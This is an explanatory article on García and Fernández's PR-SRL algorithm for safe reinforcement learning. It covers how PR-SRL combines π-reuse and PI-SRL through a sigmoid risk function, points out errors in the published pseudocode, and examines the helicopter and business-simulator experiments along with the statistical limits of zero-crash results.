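# Probabilistic Policy Reuse for Safe Reinforcement Learning: García and Fernández's PR-SRL algorithm

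## Learning without crashing, and the two methods that were combined

Policy Reuse for Safe Reinforcement Learning (PR-SRL) is an algorithm designed to train a controller, such as a helicopter's autopilot, by trial and error without crashing. *Probabilistic Policy Reuse for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Javier García and Fernando Fernández, 2019) describes it in full. The algorithm needs a teacher, an existing controller that performs the task safely but not especially well. At each step, the learner either takes the teacher's action or tries a small variation on what it has learned so far. The further the learner is from familiar situations, the more likely it is to follow the teacher.

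PR-SRL reuses one policy, the teacher's, and the teacher's task is the same as the learner's. The name can mislead because in the work that introduced the term "policy reuse", the old policies come from a library that an agent built up while solving earlier, different tasks.

García and Fernández combined two older methods to make PR-SRL. One is π-reuse, a way of mixing an old policy into new learning, which Fernández published with Manuela Veloso in 2006. The other is PI-SRL, García and Fernández's safe-learning algorithm from 2012.

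### Why a penalty for crashing is not enough

Reinforcement learning is a family of methods in which a program, the agent, learns a task by attempting it. At every step the agent reads the current state (the numbers that describe its situation), takes an action and receives a reward, a number that scores how the step went. Its policy is the rule that gives the action to take in each state. The aim is a policy that earns as much reward as possible over the long run. The usual measure of that is the return, which Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, defines as a sum of future rewards in which later ones count for less:

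G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. At γ = 0.95, a reward of 1 that arrives 20 steps from now adds 0.95²⁰, or about 0.36, to the return. An episode is one attempt at the task, and it ends when the agent enters a terminal state or runs out of steps.

García and Fernández's main example is a simulated helicopter that has to hover in wind as close as possible to a fixed point. Twelve numbers describe its state, including its position, velocity and how fast it is turning. Each action consists of four numbers. An episode lasts 6,000 steps unless the helicopter crashes first.

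An agent that always repeated the best action it had found would never discover a better one, so it has to explore. A standard method, ε-greedy, takes a random action with a small probability ε and the action estimated to be best the rest of the time. This does no harm in a game. *Learning to Play* (Plaat, 2026) traces the methods that led to AlphaGo, the Go program that beat the champion Lee Sedol 4–1 in 2016. A program like AlphaGo can lose many practice games against itself, and each loss uses only a little computing time.

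Random exploration is more dangerous with a helicopter. At ε = 0.01, the agent would take about 60 random actions in every full episode, some of them when the helicopter was already tilting. Attaching a very large negative reward to crashing would not prevent the first crash, because the agent learns what an action is worth from the rewards that follow it. One crash is also unlikely to teach it enough, since it will almost never meet exactly the same state twice. García and Fernández point out that the first impact would probably destroy the helicopter, so the agent could not continue learning with it.

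García and Fernández raise two problems with letting the agent crash in a simulator and then moving the finished policy to the real machine. Some tasks have no simulator, and a policy that was safe in simulation may be unsafe on the real machine, where the agent then needs a safe way to keep learning. Their goal is safe exploration, meaning that the agent tries new actions during learning without entering states that cause damage.

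They borrow their definition of those states from Peter Geibel and Fritz Wysotzki, who worked on risk in reinforcement learning in the early 2000s. The set S of all states contains a set Φ of error states, which end the episode with damage to the agent or something else, and a set Γ of states in which an episode ends normally. No state belongs to both Φ and Γ. García and Fernández's 2012 paper, *Safe Exploration of State and Action Spaces in Reinforcement Learning*, lists the limits for the helicopter. It has crashed if its speed along any main axis exceeds 5 metres per second, if it is more than 20 metres off position, if it spins faster than two full turns a second, or if it points more than 30 degrees away from its target orientation. Error states can also be financial. In a business simulator they use, a company goes bankrupt, and the episode ends, when its losses exceed 10% of its net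 assets.

### π-reuse: borrowing from an old policy

Fernández and Veloso, in *Probabilistic Policy Reuse in a Reinforcement Learning Agent*, were after speed. A robot that has learned to reach one room of an office should not have to start from nothing when the goal moves to another. Call the finished policy Π_past and the one under construction Π_new. At each step the agent does one of two things:

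- with probability ψ, it takes the action that Π_past gives;
- with probability 1 − ψ, it acts ε-greedily on Π_new.

Whichever policy supplies the action, the agent uses the outcome to improve Π_new. This calls for a learning rule that can learn about one policy while the agent executes another, and Fernández and Veloso use the best-known one, Q-learning. It keeps an estimate Q(s, a) of the return that follows from taking action a in state s. After each step, which brings a reward r and a new state s′, it moves that estimate a little:

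Q(s, a) ← (1 − α) Q(s, a) + α [r + γ max Q(s′, a′)]

Here α sets the size of the update, and the maximum is taken over all actions a′ available in s′. Because the rule uses the value of the best next action rather than the one the agent takes next, the new policy can still learn from steps chosen by the old one.

After each step of an episode, the agent multiplies the probability ψ of following the old policy by a decay factor υ, so at step h the probability is ψυ^(h−1). It returns to its full value at the start of the next episode. Fernández and Veloso set ψ = 1 and υ = 0.95, so the agent always follows the old policy on the first step. The probability falls from 0.513 at the 14th step to 0.488 at the 15th. Over an episode of 100 steps, the old policy supplies about 20 of the actions, most of them early.

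They tie the random actions to the same schedule by setting ε to 1 minus the current ψ. Here ε is the chance of acting greedily, the reverse of its usual meaning. *Learning domain structure through probabilistic policy reuse in reinforcement learning* (Fernández and Veloso, 2012) plots the three resulting probabilities over an episode. Their values at a few steps are as follows:

| Step | Follow the old policy | Best action of the new policy | Random action |
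|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| 15 | 48.8% | 26.2% | 25.0% |
| 30 | 22.6% | 59.9% | 17.5% |
| 50 | 8.1% | 84.5% | 7.4% |
| 100 | 0.6% | 98.8% | 0.6% |

The reward arrives at the goal, so the agent learns the last steps before the goal first. This is why it becomes greedy late in the episode.

The 2006 test took place on an office map of 24 by 21 cells, divided into rooms. The robot moves one cell north, east, south or west, with a random error of up to a fifth of a cell. It earns a reward of 1 if it reaches the goal within 100 steps and 0 otherwise. Fernández and Veloso gave each strategy 2,000 episodes, repeated the run ten times, and tracked the average gain, which is the mean discounted reward over all episodes so far. With γ at 0.95, a robot that reached the goal in 31 steps every time would have an average gain of about 0.2.

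Without an old policy to reuse, a robot acting at random had an average gain near zero. A purely greedy learner reached nearly 0.1, and a learner that shifted gradually from random to greedy actions finished highest of the four strategies tested. Reusing a policy whose goal lay in the same room as the new one raised the average gain above 0.15 within 100 episodes and to about 0.2 after 400. A somewhat less suitable policy passed 0.1 after 200 episodes and settled around 0.15 after 500. Two policies for quite different tasks kept the gain below 0.05, which was worse than learning from scratch. This is unsurprising, because under the decay schedule the robot began every episode by walking towards the wrong room.

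So π-reuse helps only if someone picks the right policy to reuse, and much of Fernández and Veloso's paper deals with how an agent can pick one from a library itself. The selection worked in their later experiments, where an agent given only dissimilar policies gave up on all of them and learned greedily on its own. PR-SRL leaves out this selection step because a teacher for the same task cannot send the learner to the wrong room.

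π-reuse does not address safety. On the office map, a robot that drives into a wall stays where it is and loses a step. The old policy might be useful, but it need not be safe. The probability of following it depends on how many steps have passed, not on the agent's state, so an agent that strayed into danger at step 90 would have about a 1% chance of following the old policy.

### PI-SRL: treating the unfamiliar as risky

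PI-SRL, short for Policy Improvement through Safe Reinforcement Learning, makes the choice depend on the state, so it needs a measure of how risky each state is. Geibel and Wysotzki had defined a state's risk as the probability that an agent following its policy from there ends up in an error state. García and Fernández point out that an agent can estimate this probability only by visiting error states repeatedly, which safe reinforcement learning is meant to avoid.

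García and Fernández use unfamiliarity as a proxy for risk. They count a state as risky if it is far from every state the agent has a stored action for, reasoning that an agent that doesn't know what to do is more likely to get into trouble. The agent can compute this without ever having crashed. However, many unfamiliar states are harmless, and a familiar state may be right next to an error state.

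The agent's memory is a case base. Each case holds a state, an action and an estimate of the return that follows from that state. To act, the agent finds the stored state nearest to its present one and takes the action stored with it, so the case base serves as the learned policy. "Nearest" refers to ordinary Euclidean distance over the n numbers that describe a state:

d(s, s′) = √[(s₁ − s′₁)² + … + (sₙ − s′ₙ)²]

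A threshold θ then divides the state space. A state within θ of some stored state is known, and all others are unknown. The risk function of PI-SRL is a step:

- risk = 0 if the distance to the nearest stored state is below θ;
- risk = 1 otherwise.

With θ = 0.3, a state at distance 0.29 has a risk of 0, so the agent chooses its own action, while a state at distance 0.31 has the maximum risk of 1, so the teacher chooses the action.

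García and Fernández assume three things about the teacher, which they also call the baseline behaviour. It can demonstrate the task safely. In unknown states, its actions make an error state less likely and help return the agent to known ones. Its performance is also well below the optimum, since otherwise the agent would gain nothing by learning. Their teachers are automatic controllers. A human could in principle be the teacher, but García and Fernández note in the later paper that the learner may need an answer every few seconds for hours.

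Learning has two stages. In the first, the agent copies the teacher. It starts with an empty case base, and whenever it meets an unknown state, the teacher acts and the agent stores the state with the teacher's action. In known states, the agent uses the stored action. The case base gradually handles more of the steps, and in a car-parking task it handled nearly every step after 40 or 50 attempts.

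García and Fernández also tried the simpler method of recording everything the teacher does. With the helicopter, 100 episodes of recording produced 600,000 cases and a policy that crashed continually. Each borrowed action is slightly wrong for the current state, and the errors add up until the helicopter drifts into states that the teacher never visited and the recording doesn't cover. The two-way scheme probably avoids this because the copy does some of the flying while it is still learning. When its errors take the helicopter into an unfamiliar state, the teacher takes over and the case base gains an entry for that state. With a limit of about 50,000 cases, the resulting policy hovered without crashing, though slightly less well than the teacher.

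In the second stage, the agent tries to improve on the copied policy. It first runs that policy for a number of episodes and sets each case's value to the average return that followed its stored state. Then, in known states, it adds random noise to the stored action, drawn from a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution with standard deviation σ, so most changes are small. In an unknown state, the teacher acts until the agent is back in a known state. A larger σ lets the agent find better actions sooner, but it also takes the agent further from its current behavior and into unknown states more often.

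The agent changes its case base only after an episode whose total reward comes close to the best so far. For each known state in such an episode it computes

δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s)

where V is the stored value. A positive δ means that the step turned out better than the case base predicted, and the agent then replaces the old action with the noisy one and raises the stored value. Unknown states from the episode join the case base along with the teacher's actions. When memory fills up, the cases that the agent uses least drop out.

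In the car-parking task, the teacher took the long way round an obstacle, and the policy copied from it did the same. After 50 attempts, the car was cutting the corner more closely. After 100, it had also found a shorter route on the other side of the obstacle, and by 200 the cases for the old route had disappeared. As the policy improved, the car drove nearer to the obstacle, which made a collision more likely.

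### Asking too late

García and Fernández conceded in 2012 that PI-SRL could not prevent every failure. They wrote that the algorithm would often explore into error states where those states border the known region. In 2019 they attributed these failures to the step in the risk function. The agent keeps adding noise to its actions right up to distance θ, and the teacher takes control only once the state counts as unknown. By then a helicopter may be tilting or falling in a way that no controller can correct, and they argued that calling on the teacher at that point only delays the failure.

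One of the 2012 experiments is consistent with this account. García and Fernández took a parking policy that the agent had learned under mild steering disturbance, tripled the disturbance and set σ to 0, so that the agent added no exploratory noise of its own. The car hit the wall repeatedly, even though the teacher took charge in every unknown state. The teacher may have taken over too late, or it may have been unable to steer well under that much disturbance. The experiment does not show which.

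If the problem is that the teacher steps in too late, it should start before the agent reaches the boundary and step in more often as the agent gets closer. PI-SRL measures how close the agent is, but only uses this to switch the teacher on or off. π-reuse has a probability, ψ, that can take any value between 0 and 1, but it depends on the step count. PR-SRL replaces ψ with a function that rises gradually with the agent's distance from known states.

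## How the algorithm runs, step by step

Replacing ψ is one of four changes that turn π-reuse into PR-SRL. García and Fernández list them as follows:

| In π-reuse | In PR-SRL |
|---|---|
| The old policy, Π_past | The teacher |
| The policy under construction, Π_new | The case base |
| The probability ψ of following the old policy | The risk function |
| ε-greedy exploration | Gaussian noise added to the stored action |

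*A Comprehensive Survey on Safe Reinforcement Learning* (García and Fernández, 2015) had already described the teacher, the case base and a sigmoid risk function as the replacements. It credited the algorithm to a 2013 paper by García and colleagues.

The risk depends on the agent's state, not on the step number, so the probability of following the teacher can rise or fall during an episode. It tends to fall over training because, as the case base grows, fewer states are far from a stored one.

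The random choice has two outcomes instead of the three in π-reuse: the teacher's action or a noisy stored one. García and Fernández dropped ε-greedy because their tasks have continuous actions. Unless σ is 0, the agent explores on every step that it controls, but its actions always stay close to ones it has already stored. This makes learning faster and less dangerous. García and Fernández concede that the agent can get stuck with a policy that no small change improves, even if a very different policy would be better. The noise is as strong at the edge of the known region as in the middle. For future work, they suggest varying σ with the distance from unknown states.

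PR-SRL also replaces Q-learning with PI-SRL's method of updating the case base, although García and Fernández don't list this among the changes. Q-learning's update requires the maximum over all available actions, which is hard to compute when there are infinitely many.

### What exactly is reused

Fernández and Veloso define a domain as the states, the actions and the way actions change the state. A task is a domain plus a reward function. Their robot reused policies across tasks, since the office stayed the same while the goal moved.

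PR-SRL involves a single task and uses no policies from other tasks. In the helicopter experiments, the teacher is a hovering controller that came with the software for a reinforcement learning competition, and the learner also has to hover, for the same rewards. The agent treats the teacher as a black box that takes a state and returns an action, and the teacher need not have learned its behavior. García and Shafie (2020) used PR-SRL in the same way on a real NAO robot in *Teaching a humanoid robot to walk faster through Safe Reinforcement Learning*, with a safe but slow walk as the teacher.

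Transferring a safe policy from one task to another requires a more complex method. In *Reinforcement Learning by Guided Safe Exploration* (2023), Yang, Simão and colleagues first train a "guide" in a simulator or laboratory where accidents are acceptable. The guide learns what is unsafe and how to explore widely, without knowing the eventual task. It then helps a "student" learn the real task safely. The two tasks must share the same actions, and there must be a mapping between their states that preserves what is dangerous. PR-SRL avoids these requirements, but it must be given a controller that can already do the task.

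### The gradual risk function

Let d be the distance from the current state to the nearest stored state. The risk should be close to 0 when d is small and close to 1 when d is well above the threshold θ, with a smooth rise in between. A sigmoid, or S-shaped curve, has this form:

risk = 1 / (1 + exp(−k(d/θ − 1)))

Here exp(x) means e to the power x, and k sets how steep the curve is. The risk is 0.5 at d = θ for every value of k.

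This curve would let the agent explore on half of its steps at the threshold, and still fairly often just beyond it. García and Fernández call it a false negative when the agent explores although its state is unknown, and they regard these steps as the really risky ones. To make them rarer, they move the whole curve to the left by θ/k, so that the risk starts to climb sooner:

risk = 1 / (1 + exp(−(k(d/θ − 1) + 1)))

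With θ = 0.3 and k = 6, the shift is 0.05, and the risk reaches 0.5 at a distance of 0.25 instead of 0.3. The drawback is that the teacher acts more often in known states, where the agent could otherwise try out improvements.

García and Fernández's own manuscript subtracts θ/k from d in both the equation and the pseudocode, which puts −1 where the formula above has +1 and moves the curve to the right. But they write that the curve shifts to the left to reduce false negatives. Their measurements fit a shift to the left, since it cut false negatives in the helicopter task by more than half and increased the number of known states in which the teacher acted. A shift to the right would tend to do the opposite on both counts. The minus sign is almost certainly a mistake, and the version with +1 is the one to use, but anyone implementing the algorithm should still check the formula in the published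 journal article.

The three versions compare as follows for θ = 0.3 and k = 6:

| Distance d | No shift | Shifted left (+1) | As printed (−1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.002 | 0.007 | 0.001 |
| 0.15 | 0.05 | 0.12 | 0.02 |
| 0.25 | 0.27 | 0.50 | 0.12 |
| 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.73 | 0.27 |
| 0.45 | 0.95 | 0.98 | 0.88 |

The sign matters at the threshold, where the agent would explore 73% of the time with the printed formula but explores 27% of the time with the left shift.

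The agent makes a new random choice at every step, which limits how long it is likely to go without the teacher. At a distance of 0.3, the probability that it takes three steps in a row by itself is 0.27³, or about 2%. Under PI-SRL, an agent just inside the threshold would take all three steps by itself.

The effect of k is less simple than "lower is safer". These are the risks for the left-shifted curve, again with θ = 0.3:

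| Distance d | k = 1 | k = 3 | k = 6 | k = 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.12 | 0.007 | 0.00002 |
| 0.15 | 0.62 | 0.38 | 0.12 | 0.007 |
| 0.30 | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| 0.45 | 0.82 | 0.92 | 0.98 | 0.999 |
| 0.60 | 0.88 | 0.98 | 0.999 | 1.000 |

At k = 12 the curve is already close to PI-SRL's step function. At k = 1 the shift is as large as θ, so the agent follows the teacher half the time even when it is exactly in a stored state. However long the agent trains, the teacher will supply at least half of its actions on average, which limits how far it can outperform the teacher during training.

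A lower k makes the agent more cautious inside the threshold but less cautious outside it. At twice the threshold distance, an agent with k = 1 still explores 12% of the time, compared with less than 0.1% for one with k = 6. García and Fernández recognise this drawback of a flatter curve and make the shift larger as k falls to offset it, but the table shows that this only partly works. A low k can still be safer overall if the teacher takes control often enough to keep the agent from going that far beyond the threshold.

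### One episode from start to finish

PR-SRL begins with an empty case base. García and Fernández left out PI-SRL's first stage, in which the agent copies the teacher, because they wanted to improve on the teacher rather than copy it faithfully. They also expected the early episodes to be safer, since the teacher acts more often in them, and they hoped to avoid biasing the agent towards the teacher's way of doing the task. The bias argument seems weak to me, because the first cases the agent stores are the teacher's actions anyway.

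With nothing stored, there is no nearest state to measure from. García and Fernández treat every state as unknown at this point, so the risk is 1. At each step the agent then does the following:

1. It finds the nearest stored state and computes the risk from its distance.
2. With a probability equal to the risk, it takes the teacher's action. It notes down a new case, made up of the current state, the teacher's action and a provisional value of 0.
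3. Otherwise it takes the stored action plus noise. It notes down the stored state and its old value, together with the noisy action.
4. It receives the reward and adds it to the episode's total.

These notes go on a separate list, and the case base doesn't change until the episode ends. The teacher therefore controls the whole first episode. In the helicopter task, that episode produces up to 6,000 candidate cases, against a limit of 49,735.

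When the agent explores, it records the stored state rather than its current state. In a false negative, the two states are more than θ apart. If the noisy action works well, the agent may attach it to a stored state where it would work less well, and the unknown state stays out of the case base.

After the episode, the agent gives each case from a teacher step an initial value equal to the discounted sum of rewards from the first time its state appeared until the end of the episode. This is a rough estimate from a single episode, and later visits can adjust it.

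As in PI-SRL, the agent learns from the episode only if its total reward exceeds the best total so far minus a margin Θ. García and Fernández explained in 2012 that good sequences of experience tend to lead a learner to a stable, useful policy, while bad ones can lead it to a poor policy. An episode that ends in a crash normally fails this test because of the large penalty, so the agent stores nothing from it, not even where the danger was.

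If the episode passes, the agent computes δ, the temporal-difference error that PI-SRL also uses, for each step on which it explored. Suppose that a stored state has a value of −50, the step brought a reward of −1, the next state has a value of −45, and γ is 0.95. Then

δ = −1 + 0.95 × (−45) − (−50) = 6.25

The step went better than predicted, so the noisy action replaces the stored one. With a learning rate α of 0.1, the value rises by αδ to about −49.4. If the next state had been worth −55, δ would have been −3.25, and the agent would have changed nothing.

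Ignoring negative errors protects a good action from one unlucky attempt, but it also means that a stored case's value can never fall. If a lucky gust of wind makes a poor action look good, later bad results won't lower its value. García and Fernández acknowledged in 2012 that this kind of update is risk-seeking. PR-SRL's caution comes instead from how it chooses which policy acts.

As in PI-SRL, the algorithm adds cases from teacher steps to the case base and, once it is full, deletes the least-used cases to make room. The case base has a size limit because the agent searches it for the nearest case at every step, and a larger one takes longer to search. García and Fernández considered more refined ways of choosing what to delete, such as removing the cases that contribute most to errors elsewhere, but these require repeated passes through the whole case base. Their simpler rule may discard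 useful experience of rare situations. This should hurt performance more than safety, because if a deleted case has no other case nearby, its state becomes unknown again and the teacher will probably handle it.

### Problems with the pseudocode

Someone who implemented the pseudocode literally would run into trouble, in ways that García and Fernández don't discuss.

The best total so far starts at 0. This is harmless when good episodes have positive totals, as in the 2012 car-parking task, where the teacher averaged 4.75. In the helicopter task, the rewards are penalties for being away from the target, and the teacher averages about −78,036 per episode. No episode could beat 0, so the agent would never store a case and the teacher would always have to fly the helicopter. Since the agent did learn in the experiments, the program that García and Fernández ran must have handled this differently.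 The same line appears in the pseudocode for PI-SRL's second stage, where, with such rewards, the copied policy would never have changed.

The remedy is to start the best total below anything the teacher could score, so that the first episode always passes. García and Fernández set the margin, Θ, to 5% of the best total, which makes the margin negative when the best total is negative. Subtracting it would then raise the threshold, and each new episode would have to beat the best one by 5%. Using the absolute value of the best total solves this. With a best total of −78,036, the margin is about 3,902, and any episode above −81,938 passes.

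A smaller error is that the pseudocode calculates the number of cases to remove as the limit minus the current size, which is negative whenever there are cases to remove. It should be the current size minus the limit.

The remaining problem is that the pseudocode doesn't match the stated definition of an unknown state. García and Fernández define it by distance, and say that a new case joins the memory only if it is more than θ from every stored one. In the pseudocode, though, a state counts as unknown whenever the random choice fell on the teacher, and every such state goes into the case base. With k = 6, this happens 12% of the time for a state at half the threshold distance from its nearest stored case. The case base then gains a near-duplicate of an existing case, but with the teacher's action attached. If the agent had already found a better action there, it may retrieve the teacher's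 action instead on its next visit. The near-duplicates also take up memory and push out other cases.

PI-SRL largely avoids this because its teacher acts only when the agent is at least θ from every stored state. An implementation of PR-SRL can follow the teacher whenever the random choice selects it, but store the state only if it is more than θ from the nearest stored one.

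## Setting the parameters, and what the experiments found

The user of PR-SRL must set five parameters: the distance threshold θ, the maximum number of cases η, the acceptance margin Θ, the noise σ and the steepness k. The usual way to choose them is to train with many combinations and keep the one that scores best, but each bad combination could wreck a real helicopter. García and Fernández point out that this search would cause failures while looking for settings that avoid them. Their procedure gets as much information as it can from the teacher, which doesn't crash, and then tries the remaining settings, starting with the most cautious.

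### Tuning without crashing

The threshold θ comes from a run of the teacher alone. It is the average distance between one state and the next:

θ = [d(s₁, s₂) + … + d(sₙ₋₁, sₙ)] / (n − 1)

The recommended threshold θ is about the length of one average step, so a state counts as known if it lies within about that distance of a stored state. This gave θ = 0.3 for the helicopter task and 0.01 for the car-parking task. If θ is too large, the agent treats unfamiliar states as known and experiments in them. Even the recommended value gives little gradual warning, because one average step straight out of the known region takes the agent from a stored state to the threshold. The agent probably drifts out more slowly in practice, since most steps run along the known region.

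To set η, the user runs the teacher several times from the same starting state. Wind and other random disturbances make the runs diverge. At each step i, the user finds the largest distance between the first run's state and the state of any other run j, and counts how many times θ fits into it:

η = n + Σ ⌊max d(s₀ᵢ, sⱼᵢ) / θ⌋

The brackets mean rounding down, and n is the number of steps in an episode. Without randomness, the runs would coincide and η would equal n. For the helicopter, n is 6,000 and η is 49,735. The difference of 43,735 averages more than seven per step, so the teacher's runs were on average more than seven thresholds apart.

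The margin Θ stays at 5% of the best total so far, and García and Fernández think it affects performance but not safety. A 2012 example is consistent with taking 5% of the total's absolute value, since they accepted only episodes above −14,637 when the best total was −13,940.1.

That leaves σ and k, which do control how much risk the agent takes. The search goes as follows:

1. Start with σ = 9 × 10⁻⁷ and k = 1.
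2. Train, and raise k step by step to a maximum of 12, stopping as soon as the policy is good enough.
3. If k reaches 12 without success, multiply σ by ten, put k back to 1 and repeat.

σ was the only adjustable parameter in PI-SRL, so each increase raised the noise tenfold. PR-SRL adds a second, k, so the agent first tries each new noise level with a teacher that steps in often.

The search could be very long. The experiments used k = 1, 3, 6 and 12, and their best helicopter setting was σ = 9 × 10⁻³ with k = 6, which the procedure would reach on the 19th training run. A full helicopter episode represents ten minutes of flight, so a run of 5,000 episodes, as in the experiments, comes to about 35 days in the air, and 19 such runs come to nearly two years. A real user would need much shorter runs, which would be less likely to reveal a rare crash.

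The procedure also doesn't define "good enough". García and Fernández suggest that a user who is satisfied with k = 6 can skip k = 12 and avoid its crashes. They could tell that k = 6 was satisfactory because they knew PI-SRL's best score. A user with a new task would have to set a target score in advance or keep raising k until it caused a failure.

The experiments test only part of the procedure. García and Fernández fixed σ for each task at the value that had given PI-SRL its highest score in 2012, and varied only k. This made the effect of k easier to see and tested PR-SRL at a noise level where PI-SRL was known to fail. But they had found that value by raising σ until PI-SRL crashed more often without scoring any better, and the crash-free results don't include the crashes from that search.

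### The helicopter

García and Fernández trained each version of the algorithm for 5,000 episodes of up to 6,000 steps and repeated this ten times. The baseline was the teacher's average score of −78,035.93 per episode.

García and Fernández first checked whether PI-SRL needed its copying stage. Starting from an empty case base, PI-SRL scored lower at first, because the teacher was flying, but it caught up later. The number of failures was similar with and without the copying stage. This supports dropping the stage as unnecessary, but it doesn't support their further claim that an empty start is safer, at least not for PI-SRL.

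Next they counted how often each risk function called on the teacher. These are averages per episode, with k = 12 for both versions of PR-SRL:

| | PI-SRL | PR-SRL, no shift | PR-SRL, shifted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher acts in a known state | 0 | 482.91 | 739.36 |
| Agent explores in an unknown state | 0 | 122.31 | 46.55 |

The second row gives the number of false negatives. Shifting the curve to the left cut them by 62% but led to about 256 more needless requests to the teacher. PI-SRL's teacher supplied 11% of all actions, compared with 18% for PR-SRL without the shift.

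With the shift, PR-SRL had no crashes at k = 1, 3 or 6, but it did crash at k = 12, where the curve is close to PI-SRL's step. The score rose with k, and at k = 6 it was close to PI-SRL's. Without the shift, PR-SRL did crash, though at k = 6 it crashed less often than PI-SRL and scored about the same. The shift lowered the score slightly at every k. García and Fernández present PR-SRL's failure counts and scores only in plots, so the exact differences are hard to determine.

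The drop in false negatives, which García and Fernández credit for the disappearance of crashes, can't be the whole explanation. PI-SRL has no false negatives by construction, and it still crashed. PR-SRL without the shift did explore in unknown states, yet at k = 6 it crashed less than PI-SRL. The requests that García and Fernández call needless probably account for much of the improvement, because they bring in the teacher while the helicopter is still easy to recover.

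If so, it might work just as well to make the simpler change of keeping PI-SRL's hard switch but handing over to the teacher at a distance of, say, 0.2 instead of 0.3. García and Fernández don't report such a test, so their results don't show how much of the benefit comes from the gradual curve and how much from asking the teacher earlier.

The totals from 2012 show how much PR-SRL added. That year, García and Fernández compared PI-SRL with an evolutionary method by José Antonio Martín H. and Javier de Lope, which won the helicopter event at the 2009 Reinforcement Learning Competition. The method evolves a population of neural networks by keeping the best and altering them slightly. Its starting population included a network that copied the same teacher. In the table, the learning methods' per-episode averages are their totals divided by 5,000, and the teacher's total is its average multiplied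 by 5,000.

| Method | Total over 5,000 episodes | Average per episode | Crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher alone | −39.0 × 10⁷ | −78,036 | None |
| PI-SRL, σ = 9 × 10⁻⁴ | −18.01 × 10⁷ | −36,020 | None |
| PI-SRL, σ = 9 × 10⁻³ | −7.57 × 10⁷ | −15,140 | Some |
| Evolutionary method | −7.13 × 10⁷ | −14,260 | More than PI-SRL |

PI-SRL could already learn without a crash in 2012, and the policy it learned performed more than twice as well as the teacher. But it couldn't both avoid crashes and get near the best score in the same run. PR-SRL's main advance was that it did both, at k = 6.

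PI-SRL might still have been able to do it with a different σ. The two PI-SRL rows differ by a factor of ten in σ, and García and Fernández tested nothing in between. Perhaps σ = 3 × 10⁻³ would have given PI-SRL most of the score with no crashes. They tested PR-SRL with four values of k at a single noise level, which adjusted it more finely than PI-SRL.

### The business simulator

SIMBA (SIMulator for Business Administration) is a program for teaching management in which virtual companies compete. The agent runs one company against five hand-coded opponents. It reads 12 variables, such as material costs and financial expenses, and sets 10, such as the selling price and the advertising budget. An episode lasts 52 decisions unless the company goes bankrupt. García and Fernández trained for 100 episodes and, as before, repeated each experiment ten times.

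Anyone repeating the experiment needs to know which σ García and Fernández used. They print 9 × 10⁻¹ in their account of the tuning procedure and 9 × 10¹ in their account of the experiment, a hundredfold difference. The first must be a misprint. In their 2012 results, PI-SRL gets its highest score, 6,693.58, at σ = 9 × 10¹, and they say in the later paper that they use its best-scoring value. The 2012 results also list 9 × 10⁻¹ as a low-risk setting with a weak score and no bankruptcies, whereas PI-SRL does go bankrupt in the later paper. The maximum number of cases also differs, at 503 in the later paper and 513 in the earlier one, but this is unlikely to matter.

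The pattern was the same as with the helicopter. With the shifted curve, García and Fernández saw no bankruptcies at k = 1, 3 or 6 and some at k = 12. At k = 6 the score was similar to PI-SRL's, and lower values made the agent too conservative. The risk function divides distance by θ before applying k, so k has the same meaning in tasks with very different units. A setting of k = 6 could plausibly be reasonable elsewhere, though two tasks are not much evidence.

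SIMBA is a less demanding test of safety than the helicopter. Recording the teacher's decisions had produced a policy that kept crashing the helicopter, but in SIMBA García and Fernández found that a policy recorded from 25 episodes was safe and earned an average of 3.98 million euros per episode. PI-SRL's more careful copy earned 4.02 million, and the teacher 5.24 million. The SIMBA test was also short, since a whole run contains at most 5,200 decisions, fewer than a single helicopter episode.

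The 2012 comparison also included Geibel and Wysotzki's method, which learns the probability of reaching an error state. In the helicopter task, it needed about 3,000 episodes to learn its risk estimate, and crashes became much rarer only after that. In SIMBA, there were too few bankruptcies for it to learn the estimate at all. This is one reason to use distance as a stand-in for risk.

### Worse teachers

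All of these results depend on a teacher that doesn't crash. In the helicopter task, with k = 6, García and Fernández also tried two teachers that acted partly at random and scored lower than the usual one. The "poor" teacher crashed occasionally, and the "very poor" teacher crashed constantly.

PR-SRL and PI-SRL both still learned a near-optimal policy with the poor teacher, but did much worse with the very poor one. In each case, PR-SRL crashed far less often than PI-SRL and less often than the teachers themselves. Most of its crashes came early, before the agent had moved away from the states where its teacher got into trouble.

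An experiment from 2012 suggests why a very bad start is hard to recover from. García and Fernández began PI-SRL's second stage with case bases that held bad policies. One policy averaged −91,724 per episode and crashed occasionally, and PI-SRL improved it to a near-optimal policy. The other averaged −108,548 and crashed in nearly every episode. PI-SRL improved it but then got stuck, probably because no small change could make such a policy good.

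Learning only from good episodes gives little protection when the teacher nearly always crashes. PR-SRL compares each episode with the best one so far, which may itself have ended in a crash. The agent would then store the actions that led to the crash.

### What zero crashes can prove

A method that never failed in a test may still fail sometimes. Medical researchers face the same problem when a small trial of a new drug produces no side effects. Carter and Woolson (2004), in *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies*, give the standard calculation. If each of n independent cases has the same probability p of failure, the chance of seeing no failures is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the highest failure rate that is still compatible with the result at 95% confidence:

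p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For large n, the upper bound is close to 3/n, which is known as the rule of three. At k = 6, the helicopter flew 10 × 5,000 = 50,000 episodes without a crash, so the bound is 0.006% per episode, or about one crash in 17,000. For SIMBA's 1,000 episodes, the bound is 0.3%, or about one bankruptcy in 330.

These bounds assume that episodes are independent and that the failure rate is constant, but neither is true. Each episode starts with the case base left by earlier ones, so one bad entry could affect thousands of later episodes. The failure rate also changes as the agent learns. The teacher flies the whole first episode, so that episode is about as safe as the teacher, whereas PI-SRL's helicopter crashes in 2012 came later in training.

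Counting whole training runs is safer, because each one starts afresh. None of the ten runs at k = 6 had a crash, and the formula with n = 10 gives an upper bound of 26%. The helicopter results are therefore compatible with a one-in-four chance that a new run of 5,000 episodes would include at least one crash. The same goes for a SIMBA run of 100 episodes. The true chance may be far lower, but ten runs are too few to show that.

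The 20 clean runs at k = 1 and k = 3 are weak evidence about k = 6, because those settings are more cautious. The clean record at k = 6 may also owe something to luck, since k = 6 was singled out for being the highest of four tested values that produced no failures. Luck is less likely, though, because k = 6 produced no failures in either task.

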